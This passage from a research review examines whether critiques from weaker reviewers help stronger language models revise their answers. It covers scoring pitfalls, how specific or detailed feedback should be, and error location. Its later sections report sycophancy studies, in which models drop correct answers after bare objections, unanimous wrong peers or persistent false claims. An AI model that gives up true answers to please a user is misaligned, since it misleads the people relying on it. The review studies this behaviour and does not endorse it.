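| AIME | None | 71.7% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| | One for each answer | 75.0% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that weak critiques help and that their quality is central. Both conclusions are plausible, but several of the differences are very small. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60 at pass@1, and there is no gain at pass@4. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the model solves one fewer at pass@16 with the worst critiques than with no critique. The clearest sign of harm is at pass@4, where the worst critiques lower the score by 6.6 points, or 13 questions.

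Pass@k also hides damage when k is large, because one surviving right answer is enough. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly half the time and that a critique spoils half of its right answers. Each revised answer is then right with probability 0.25, and the chance that at least one of 16 is right is

1 − (1 − 0.25)^16 = 0.99

The critique halved the model's accuracy on that question, but pass@16 fell by only about one point. A user who receives a single answer is half as likely to get a correct one, so the small drop in pass@16 is weak evidence that bad critiques are harmless. Similarly, a gain in pass@16 does not necessarily mean that the typical answer has improved.

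The labels "best" and "worst" describe how a critique affected one answer, not whether the critique was true. A false critique could be labeled best if it happened to lead to a correct repair, and a true one could be labeled worst if the model misunderstood it. Part of the difference between the best and worst critiques also comes from the method, since the k answers include the one that the critique had already repaired or spoiled. A critique that was true of one answer may also be false of another, which could explain why random reused critiques did worse than no critique on GPQA at pass@4. However, answers revised with the same critique may also vary less, which lowers pass@k.

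On IFEval, the ranking of the critiques may not reflect their quality. With k = 1 there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should give the same result, apart from chance variation in the revisions. The results are nearly the same on GPQA, but on IFEval they range from 68.3% to 73.8%, a wider spread than at pass@4 or pass@16. Either chance alone can produce differences of more than five points, or the selection did not work as the paper describes.

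The largest gains are on IFEval, but even the worst critiques raised pass@1 there by 6.7 points. As with the higher score at pass@16, much of the improvement could come from the second pass, which Jin and colleagues did not control for.

### Separating the critique from the second attempt

Yang, Harris and colleagues did include the missing control, having models revise the same drafts with and without comments from Qwen3-0.6B. On the four kinds of task scored in percentages (planning, summarizing news, solving logic puzzles and speeding up programs), the comments added an average of 4.6 to 11.1 points over revision alone. The critic's size made little difference. In the Qwen experiments, changing the critic altered scores on these tasks by at most 9 points, while changing the revising model altered them by up to 50.

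This is better evidence that weak critique helps than Jin and colleagues provide, because a second attempt can't explain the gain. But the averages include drafts or revisions from models as small as the critic, so the gain may be smaller when a strong model writes both the draft and the revision. The averages also combine answers the comments fixed with answers they spoiled, so we can't tell how many right answers were spoiled.

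Earlier, Saunders and colleagues had found a less favourable result for summaries. Revising with a critique appeared to beat revising without one only when they generated several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. Generating eight revisions without critiques and picking the best worked at least as well. Choosing among several attempts may therefore have helped as much as the critiques did.

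Even true feedback may not help a model more than starting over. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave small code models facts obtained by running their failed programs, and compared the repairs with the same number of new attempts. Seeing the failed program put a model at a disadvantage. The facts offset this, but the repairs were still no better than new attempts. Facts from running a program are about as reliable as feedback can be, so a weaker reviewer's opinion would have to offer something other than reliability to do better with these models.

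### When feedback points the wrong way

Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) report in *When Benchmarks Talk* that programs often improve after feedback that misjudges them. They reduced programming tasks to one-sentence summaries and gave these to ten code models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a user who had the full task and a correct solution, commented on each attempt for up to five rounds. Pan and colleagues call a comment *directionally correct* if it treats a correct program as correct or an incorrect one as incorrect. Between 77% and 96% of comments were directionally correct, depending on the set of tasks and the form of the comment.

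The code models also improved many programs after directionally incorrect comments. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the comments and the programs, its programs improved equally often after directionally correct and incorrect comments, as long as the comments were written in ordinary sentences or paragraphs.

The experiment doesn't test whether strong models can safely receive false critiques. As in the experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, the exchange ended as soon as an attempt succeeded, so no critique could make a correct program worse. The misleading comments treated faulty programs as correct, so they were missed faults rather than false alarms.

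The comments also contained information that the code models needed. In one task, the program had to calculate how long an airline passenger would wait for lunch, but the summary left out the order in which the attendants served the seats. A comment that supplied the order could help even if it wrongly approved the program. This task comes from APPS, where programs passed 3.4% of their tests after the models criticised their own work without seeing the full task, and 38.1% when the models received paragraphs of comments from the simulated user. The simulated user was better informed than the model, whereas a weaker reviewer is usually less well informed. The result therefore applies better to reviewers who know what they want from a model, even if they can't tell whether its work is correct.

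More worryingly, suggested changes to the code made the stronger code models' programs worse more often when the suggestions were directionally correct than when they were not. Pan and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that the user was right that the program had failed, but the model copied a replacement that introduced a new error.

### A false critique that leads to a repair

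Suppose a reviewer of the San Francisco plan falsely objects that Ronald is not free at 9:30. To check this, the model rereads the details about Ronald and finds that he is free but needs 75 minutes instead of 60. It lengthens the meeting, checks Nancy's times too, and returns a correct plan.

The critique pointed to an error that wasn't there, but the model fixed a real one after reading it. Jin and colleagues could have picked it as a "best" critique, and a training method that selects critiques only by their results would keep it. The critique deserves credit only if a neutral request to check the plan would not have led the model to find the same error. In that case, it may have helped by drawing the model's attention to the right person or by making the model check more carefully.

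The same objection could be raised against a correct plan that schedules Ronald from 9:30 to 10:45 and Nancy from 11:15 to 11:45. If the model checks the plan and keeps it, the false alarm only wastes some computation. If it accepts the objection and moves the start of Ronald's meeting to 10:15, that meeting ends at 11:30. Nancy's meeting must start by 11:30, so the visitor has no time to travel between them.

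A reviewer that raises this kind of alarm regardless of whether the plan is right gives the model no information about whether to change it. If the alarm led the model to fix 20% of its wrong plans and break 5% of its right ones, it would help only a model whose plans are wrong more than 20% of the time. A neutral request to check the plan would avoid the risk that the model believes the false claim, so it is the safer choice unless the claim makes the model check much better.

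Sometimes a reviewer correctly rejects an answer but gives the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did this when they rejected the circuit with the faulty reset because of a construct that was actually legal. An author that only replaces the construct will leave the fault in place, but one that checks the whole circuit may find it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested the effect of a true verdict alone by telling models whether their answers were right without giving a reason. Models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, but the number of wrong answers they corrected varied by model. A true verdict with a false reason is therefore most likely to help a model that can find the error on its own.

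## Vague, specific and detailed critiques

When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the circuit with the faulty reset, they were right that it didn't work but gave a false explanation. They would have made no false claim if they had written only that the circuit did not work. A weaker reviewer can often avoid mistakes by claiming less, but this gives the stronger model less information. How much a critique should contain depends on three properties that people often confuse. *Specificity* is how narrowly the critique states what to change. *Location* is whether it identifies where the error is. *Detail* is how much supporting text it includes, such as explanations, evidence and qualifications.

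Suppose a hotel charges $120 a night plus 10% tax, and a model has to calculate the cost of a stay from 3 May to 7 May. The model counts five nights, multiplies by $120 to get $600, adds $60 in tax and answers $660. The stay is only four nights, so the right answer is $528. A reviewer could respond in several ways:

- "The total is wrong." This is true but vague, and it gives no location.
- "Check the first step." This gives the location but not the change.
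- "Count four nights instead of five." This is true and specific.
- "The tax applies to one night only, so replace $60 with $12." This is specific and false, and it leads to another wrong answer, $612.

Any of these critiques could also include a paragraph about how hotels bill their guests, which would add detail without altering the requested change.

A model told only that the total is wrong has to look for the mistake, and a stronger model may well find it, but a model told to replace $60 with $12 can comply without looking. A specific critique from a weaker reviewer may therefore be more dangerous than a vague one, because the reviewer is more likely to get the particulars wrong and the model has less reason to check. The opposite is also plausible, because a specific claim is easier to refute. The model only has to reread the part of the question about tax, whereas it can't dismiss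 "the total is wrong" without redoing the whole calculation.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis. *Self-Refine* examined 35 cases in which feedback had failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. However, the feedback was also partly incorrect in 33% of the 35 successes the paper examined, so wrong details did not always prevent improvement. In *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), small models received feedback on separate kinds of error in physics problems. Feedback about misreading the question made such errors rarer in one Llama model and more common in a slightly larger one. The paper's explanation is that feedback aimed at the wrong source of failure can introduce new errors. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, suggested code changes also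 made some programs worse. But none of these experiments tested the hypothesis, which would require raising a vague false objection and a specific false one against the same correct answers.

### Naming the fault or only rejecting the answer

*Self-Refine* (2023) provided early evidence that specific feedback works better than generic feedback. The method asked the model to critique its own answer by identifying particular phrases to change and proposing a concrete action. For a slow program, "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" counted as specific and "Improve the efficiency of the code" as generic.

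| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but generic feedback produced about 70% as much improvement on two of them. In mathematics, the model's own feedback raised scores by at most 0.2 points because it found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. Scores rose by more than 5 points when an outside source told the model only whether its answer was incorrect.

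A more recent comparison, *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), found larger differences. Models translated ordinary sentences into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for how a system must behave over time. Some received corrections that identified the fault, such as a wrong time interval or a missing condition. Others were told only that the translation was incorrect and to try again. With the same retry procedure, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with the informative corrections. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, benefited most.

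A correction of this kind narrows the search for the error and may also give the model information about what the task requires.

### What the reviewer knows about the requirements

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these effects in *SEQ@K*. They measured Seq@K, the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure, and compared it with the share solved in K independent attempts, usually with K = 5.

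One set of 30 tasks required specialised knowledge and adherence to long instructions. In one of them, the model had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 separate requirements. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria. Yen and colleagues took the criteria that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many its best later attempt met. They also counted criteria that the first attempt met and the best later attempt failed. These are the combined results for five models:

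| What the model received after a failure | Failed criteria repaired | Met criteria broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict of failure | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| A critique by a critic that had not seen the criteria | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| A critique by a critic that had seen the criteria | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Verdicts and uninformed critiques led to about as many repairs as starting again, while informed critiques led to twice as many. An uninformed critique can also be specific, but its details may concern things the grader doesn't require.

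Informed critics helped even when they asked questions instead of giving instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6 Max received probing questions from both kinds of critic. They repaired 31% to 44% of the failed criteria after uninformed questions and 70% to 75% after informed ones. Informed critiques also helped when the critic was no more capable than the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 repaired 77% and 76% of the failed criteria when they were given the criteria and criticised their own answers.

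This is encouraging for weaker reviewers who know what they want, but the informed critics had the unusual advantage of having read the exact criteria the grader used. Every exchange also stopped once an answer met all the criteria, so there is again no measure of how often critique makes a right answer worse.

Fixing one fault sometimes caused another. In the podcast task, GPT-5.2 at first failed four requirements. By its fifth attempt it had met all four at some point, but it was now proposing rewrites of material that it should have referred to someone else because it was so serious, and it never passed. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions across four benchmarks, and 44% of them followed all the valid feedback. Many of those still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. A list of faults doesn't show the model what to leave alone,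 so a reviewer might prevent some of this damage by also naming the parts that are right.

Bare verdicts were much more useful to one model in coding. The table shows the share of 40 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro that each model solved within five attempts. The verdict was one sentence saying that the model's code had failed hidden tests, followed by a request to revise it. The test details showed up to two failed tests, with the input, expected output and actual output for each.

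| Model | Independent attempts | Pass-or-fail verdicts | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Sonnet gained 26 points from verdicts alone on one set of programming tasks and 17 points on another. Yen and colleagues suggest that it can work out why its code failed. Programmers can often do this by tracing the code, but reasoning alone may not reveal a criterion that the task never stated. A verdict may therefore be enough when the model has the information it needs and can use it. However, these verdicts came from tests, and a weaker reviewer's verdicts would be less reliable.

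### Pointing to the place of the error

A reviewer may see where an answer goes wrong without knowing how to fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested how much it helps a model to know only where its mistake is. They collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. Each solution had a label marking its first wrong step, if it had one. PaLM 2 received no explanation of the mistake. It kept everything before the wrong step, wrote a different version of that step and continued to a new answer.

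PaLM 2 corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers this way, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. It also lost up to 11% of its right answers, all from solutions that contained a mistake, because the procedure didn't change solutions without one. An accurate critique of the reasoning can therefore make a model lose a right answer that it reached by luck or by a second mistake.

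Tyen and colleagues calculated what these rates would mean for the object-tracking puzzles. A model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The second figure assumes that the better model would lose right answers at the same rate, which is based on only three losses among 45 answers.

The location also has to be correct reasonably often. In simulations, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate on most puzzles once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right. Equal rates cancel out only if the model starts with as many wrong answers as right ones, so a stronger model would need more accurate locations. GPT-4, the best model at the time at finding the first mistake, found it in 53% of cases. A small classifier, tested on each puzzle after training on the others, did better than PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%. People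 without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about the first mistake in the four puzzles they annotated. Tyen and colleagues had chosen puzzles with clear-cut errors, so this doesn't show that people could do the same with a difficult proof.

Later work confirms that finding the first mistake is hard. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find it in a student's work even when given a correct solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the task as difficult for strong verifiers. One reason is that a mistake may become visible only several steps later. In the hotel example, a reviewer might notice that $60 is too much tax and blame the tax calculation, although the mistake was in the number of nights.

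When a critique correctly locates a mistake, explaining the mistake may add little. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on financial problems that it had got wrong. They cut each failed solution off just before the first mistake, gave a copy of the model a hint about the mistake, and trained the original to continue as the copy did. A typical hint explained that a landlord's loss from vacant apartments should be calculated on the rent alone, without income from parking and laundry. Training with these hints raised accuracy on a separate test by 3.03 points, while training with the same hint for every problem, "Your mistake is conceptual", raised it by 3.36. Hints from a model six times larger gave no material advantage.

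The fixed hint didn't specify what to change, but the place was clear because the cut had already removed the faulty step. A weaker reviewer would find it harder to make that cut, since the model that chose where to cut could see the correct answer. The result also applies to training, and a model that reads a critique during a conversation may need more explanation.

A critique can also name the kind of error, but a weaker reviewer may name the wrong one. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions about images, together with reasoning that contained one mistake, and asked them to choose the type of mistake from a list of four, which included misreading the image and misapplying outside knowledge. The best of 12 models chose correctly for 67% of the mistakes, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts. Models were more likely to answer a question correctly if they had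 correctly diagnosed the mistake in its reasoning. Diagnosing a mistake therefore seems to use much of the same ability as solving the problem, and a weaker reviewer has less of that ability.

### How much detail to include

A specific critique can be short or long. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) varied the length and supporting detail of critiques while trying to keep their substance the same. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records in six directions, such as English to German and German to Chinese. Each model also scored and commented on all seven models' translations, including its own, without seeing a reference translation.

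GPT-OSS-20B wrote a short and a long version of 29,400 of these comments, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. Short versions averaged 45% of the original comment's length, while long versions were about as long as the original. The translator then revised the same first translation separately, once with each version. For a comment on a German passage about heart disease, the short version gave the score, named the two mistranslated phrases and recommended revising them. The long version also covered what the translation got right, what the German meant and why a score of 75 was appropriate.

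Liu and colleagues also had comments rewritten in different formats and tones. They scored the results with xCOMET, an automatic metric that estimates the quality of a translation from the source sentence and the translation:

| What the translator received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unrevised first translation) | 83.46 |
| Original comment | 82.13 |
| Short version | 83.30 |
| Long version | 80.67 |
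| Version with labelled fields | 83.69 |
| Version in a single paragraph | 83.43 |
| Neutral version | 83.50 |
| Positive version | 81.78 |
| Negative version | 81.69 |

The first two rows are averages over all the translations and the others cover only the 29,400 selected cases, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The comparison of short and long versions is much more reliable, because short feedback scored higher in all 42 combinations of translator and direction, by an average of 2.63 points (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 3.05).

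Short feedback did less harm than long feedback, but it did not improve the translations. A second pass without feedback raised the score by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700 translations, so asking the translator to try again may have been at least as good as sending it a short critique. Critique was riskiest for the stronger translators. Gemma3-27B's score fell from 85.60 to 84.06 even when the most helpful other model served as critic in each translation direction, while the score of the weakest translator, Mistral-7B, rose from 79.26 to 80.53.

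Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why detail did harm. Extra material may draw the translator's attention to more things to change, and short comments may resemble the direct instructions that models learn to follow in training. Length alone does not explain the harm well, because longer comments did not score noticeably worse than shorter ones within either the short or the long group.

Other results make the advantage of brevity less certain. When the reviewers wrote the short or long comments directly, the difference shrank to 1.15 points. Rewriting itself did some harm, since a version that stayed close to the original wording scored 1.87 points below the original comment. The single-paragraph version scored as well as the short one, although its instructions did not ask for cuts. In a smaller test with three translators and two rounds of revision, the original comments scored 81.9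 after the first round and the short versions 79.4. After the second round, the scores were almost equal, at 78.8 and 78.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the long versions than for shortening every comment.

Both positive and negative wording scored almost two points below neutral wording. This resembles the finding that praise and threats to self-esteem both make feedback less useful to people, but some of the apparent effect of negative wording may have a simpler explanation, which is that the rewording made some criticism untrue. Only 7 of the 12 negative versions that Liu and colleagues had checked kept the substance of the original comment. One turned a comment on a translation with a score of 95 out of 100 into a broadly unfavourable judgment.

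No person judged the translations, and an automatic metric can miss a change of meaning or favour a certain style. Short feedback also did better than long feedback on a second metric, MetricX-24, in a sample of 1,008 cases. That metric showed no difference between the labelled fields and the original comments, so the results for format are less certain. The results for tone come from xCOMET alone.

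Detail can also help. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score an answer against a criterion, give a reason, suggest a change and then rewrite the answer. GPT-5 judged 73.5% of the rewritten answers to be improvements, compared with 60.5% for a version trained without reasons, 61.6% for one trained without suggestions and 62.4% for one trained only to rewrite. Reasons and suggestions therefore helped only when combined. These models wrote the critique themselves, so part of the benefit may come from working through the problem before rewriting, which a model reading someone else's explanation doesn't necessarily do.

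Cutting the record of earlier attempts can also do harm. When Yen and colleagues replaced a model's previous attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a set of medical questions and by 6.1 points on the specialised tasks, but barely changed in coding. Leaving material out seems safest when it only supports a point already clear from the model's own answer, as in translation, and riskier when the model can't recover what the reviewer omitted.

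### What a reviewer can specify without solving the task

People often leave out the most useful information. Sharma and colleagues cite comments from ChatGPT conversations such as "The flow is not natural", which doesn't identify a sentence or describe what would sound better. They interviewed 16 regular users and found four barriers to good feedback: users lacked common ground with the system, struggled to verify its answers, struggled to communicate the problem, and included too little information in their feedback. They then built an interface with aids for each barrier. In a test, 20 people gave better and more frequent feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. Poor feedback is therefore partly a result of how developers ask for it. A reviewer who can't solve the task can still supply at least three useful things.

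A reviewer can help a model by stating exactly what an answer must contain, just as specific goals help people more than an instruction to do their best. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 problems in 11 fields and let them revise their answers over five turns. Most gained little on their own but improved greatly with feedback based on a checklist. Without it, even reasoning models kept fixing aspects they had already dealt with. Requirements can also come from the user's own preferences, which the model has no way to deduce. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), revisions based on a user's comment won 51.0% of comparisons with revisions made without it and lost 37.6%. The requirements have to be real, since inventing them was one of the main causes of false alarms among Mahmud's circuit reviewers.

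A reviewer can also supply test cases. Someone who finds the hotel bill confusing may still know that a stay from 3 May to 4 May is one night. The model's way of counting gives two, which exposes the mistake without anyone working out the full price. In one programming task that Yen and colleagues examined, the tests called a function that the instructions had never named, so every model was bound to fail unless it guessed the name. After a failed test revealed the name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed. A test case with the wrong expected result would be a specific but false critique, though the model can check a small example more easily than a judgment on the whole answer. Such errors occur even in formal benchmarks. Yen and colleagues set aside 131 revisions because the feedback contained no valid request, for example when a test contradicted the instructions.

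Finally, a reviewer can report where it stopped following the reasoning, for example by saying, "I follow the prices, but I don't see how you get five nights." This gives a location without claiming there is a mistake or proposing a change, so it can be true even if the answer is right. The results with PaLM 2 and with the financial problems suggest that a capable model can make good use of a location with little other information, and the specialised tasks showed that a well-informed question can prompt a repair. But a weaker reviewer may be confused by a step that is correct but difficult, and none of these experiments tested reports of confusion. Whether such reports do less damage than ordinary objections would depend on whether the stronger model explains the step or needlessly changes it.

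## Disagreement, authority and tone without evidence

A reviewer can press for a change without finding a fault. It can answer anything with "you are wrong" or "are you sure?", add an expert's title, or report that everyone else disagrees. Even the weakest reviewer can write such messages, and they contain no claim about the task that the model could check. They are a simple test of premise 3 of the argument for weak critique. If a stronger model can recognise and set aside a groundless objection, it should keep its right answers when it receives one.

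### From "Are you sure?" to a controlled comparison

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured one form of it in *Are You Sure?*, using the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five messages. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

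GPT-4, the most accurate of the ten, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers but only 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because about 88% of its initial answers were right. Claude 2 changed 53% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by 25 points. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the human preferences that developers use to train models.

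FlipFlop had no control in which the model made a second pass without feedback, but *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* does. The study trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three stages to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The model first imitated a larger model's written reasoning, then trained on its own correct answers, and finally went through *preference optimisation*, which taught it to favour its own correct answers over incorrect ones.

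After each stage, the model answered 5,000 test questions and then received a second message that did not depend on whether its answer was right. The neutral message asked it to review its work and either restate the answer or revise it. The other messages said that the answer might be faulty, that it was incorrect, that it was correct, or that an evaluator had marked it incorrect. The table gives the damage and repair rates after the first and last stages. The bottom row shows the results when the model answered the question again from scratch.

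| Second message | Damage rate, first stage | Repair rate, first stage | Damage rate, last stage | Repair rate, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 5.7% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| "There may be an issue" | 10.6% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| "Your answer above is incorrect" | 31.0% | 6.3% | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 26.6% | 5.2% | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| "Your answer above is correct" | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
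| None (fresh attempt) | 41.8% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 17.4% |

The neutral request caused few losses, so the second pass itself can't explain the damage. When told its answer was incorrect, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At the last stage's rates, such a message would raise accuracy only for a model whose initial answers were wrong more than 83% of the time.

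The model also rarely fixed a wrong answer after being told, correctly, that it was wrong. A fresh attempt corrected 17% of the wrong answers, almost three times as many. At the last stage, a fresh attempt also lost fewer right answers. A developer whose reviewer only rejects answers would therefore have done better to discard the conversation and ask this model again. Rejection made the model write phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" about four times as often as the neutral request did, but the extra reconsidering did not lead it to the right product.

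Accuracy fell by 3.7 points relative to the neutral request after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after preference optimisation. Much of this increase comes from the model's higher accuracy, though the paper describes it as growing fragility. With the first stage's damage and repair rates, the final model would still have lost 7.6 points. The damage rate had fallen to 21.5% after the second stage, but preference optimisation raised it to 32.3%. Rewarding flattery can't be the cause, because this stage rewarded correct answers rather than answers that people liked.

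Two details of the method probably made the damage worse. The message that called an answer incorrect also told the model to "give the correct product", so a model that followed instructions had to change its answer, whereas the neutral message allowed it to keep the answer. The milder message did not include that instruction and did about a third as much damage. The software also removed the reasoning behind the model's earlier answer, leaving only the answer itself. The study tested these messages only on its 8-billion-parameter model, not on the 27-billion-parameter model it also trained, which was right about 79% of the time.

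### How much an objection should count

The paper argues that an ideal model would ignore these messages because they contain no information about the reaction. That is true in the experiment, where the messages were unrelated to the truth, but nothing available to the model showed this. An objection without a reason is still evidence if the reviewer is usually right, and the model should weigh it accordingly.

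The right weight is easy to calculate for a question with two possible answers. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer, as a probability, and q the share of questions the reviewer gets right. If the two make their errors independently and the reviewer prefers the other answer, the model's confidence should become

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

A model that is 80% confident in its answer and meets an objection from a reviewer with 70% accuracy should lower its confidence to 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% and keep its answer. An objection without evidence should change the answer only when the model is less confident than the reviewer is accurate, because only then does the model's updated confidence fall below one half. For a stronger model with a weaker reviewer, this should happen mainly on questions that the model finds unusually hard.

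Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it which latitude another model had chosen and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They had made up the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, after adjusting them to match its real accuracy.

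Opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. In the example above, a fall 2.6 times too large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. With an adviser of 70% accuracy, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 96%, although under the formula it should switch only below 70%. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence, but Gemma still switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 77%.

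Those thresholds come from trials in which the experimenters hid Gemma's first answer from it. When the answer stayed visible, Gemma changed it after opposing advice in 39% of cases instead of 85%, and never changed it without advice. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence even though it gave no new information. After allowing for this boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still had twice the weight it deserved. The two errors partly cancelled out, leaving Gemma slightly overconfident. GPT-4o showed similar patterns, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to use the advice at all.

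### Majorities and titles

A weaker reviewer might seem more convincing if several others agree with it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model saw the answers of six simulated peers, in lines such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. In the unanimous conditions, all six peers chose either the right answer or the same wrong one. In the mixed condition, three chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

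| Model | Damage rate, mixed peers | Damage rate, all peers wrong | Repair rate, mixed peers | Repair rate, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Peers who were unanimously wrong raised the damage rate by 47 points, while peers who were unanimously right raised the repair rate by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

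The results show that a wrong majority can do great damage, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between damage and repair. The mixed peers already gave the right answer three votes and each alternative one, so moving to six right votes is a smaller change than moving to six wrong ones. Qwen shows the problem most clearly. It followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and its repair rate rose less than its damage rate only because the mixed peers had already corrected more than half of its errors.

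The two rates also come from different questions, as Qu and colleagues point out. Models can only lose right answers on questions they were able to solve, while the wrong answers they correct come from questions they failed, which are likely to be harder. Another of their figures allows a fairer comparison because it covers only questions the models had got wrong. When all the peers shared a wrong answer, the models switched to it 56.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% when the shared answer was right. On these questions, the models seem to have followed the majority about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

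The experiment had no condition in which the models answered a second time without peers. In the closest condition, all six peers said they were unsure, and the models still changed 25% of their answers. The four models also differed too much for the average to describe any of them well, and all have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The peers gave no reasons for their answers. A false reason might make a wrong majority more persuasive, or it might expose the mistake to a model able to check the reasoning.

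Titles influenced the models less than the number of peers who agreed. When peers disagreed and one had a title such as "team leader" or "research director", the damage rate rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and the repair rate fell from 32.7% to 30.4%. When peers were unanimous, a title added only two or three points. A further test varied the number of titled peers from one to five, but it can't separate the effect of titles from the effect of votes. Every peer without a title supported the opposing answer, so the titled side also grew from a minority of one to a majority of five. Over that range, the models' adoption of the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong.

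Other experiments also suggest that rank adds little to plain disagreement. In FlipFlop, the message "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 22.9 points. A message with nearly the same words and a claim to a doctorate in linguistics lowered it by 17.9. "Are you sure?" alone lowered it by 8.1, so the models responded much more to the statement of disagreement than to the credential. In the chemistry study, saying that an evaluator had marked an answer incorrect did slightly less damage than saying, without attribution, that it was incorrect.

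Qu and colleagues tried two common prompts that ask a model to think harder. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the damage rate with unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also lowered the repair rate. Adding a turn in which the model reflected on the conversation and revised its answer if necessary reduced the damage rate to 41.2%, but also cut the repair rate with unanimous right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. Reflection mostly returned the model to its first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

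Neither prompt enabled the models to tell good advice from bad. Either prompt could still be useful to a stronger model with a weak reviewer, because the stronger model has few wrong answers to correct. But leaving out the reviewer would give it the same protection from bad advice with no extra work.

### Recent models under sustained pressure

The most capable recent models also give in when the disagreement goes on long enough. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) tested four commercial models with 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was confident, mistaken and impossible to convince. It challenged each reply until the model either stated the false belief as a general truth in its own words or had replied 25 times. The table shows how many conversations ended with the model giving in.

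| Model | False facts, by reply 5 | False facts, by reply 25 | Stereotypes, by reply 5 | Stereotypes, by reply 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
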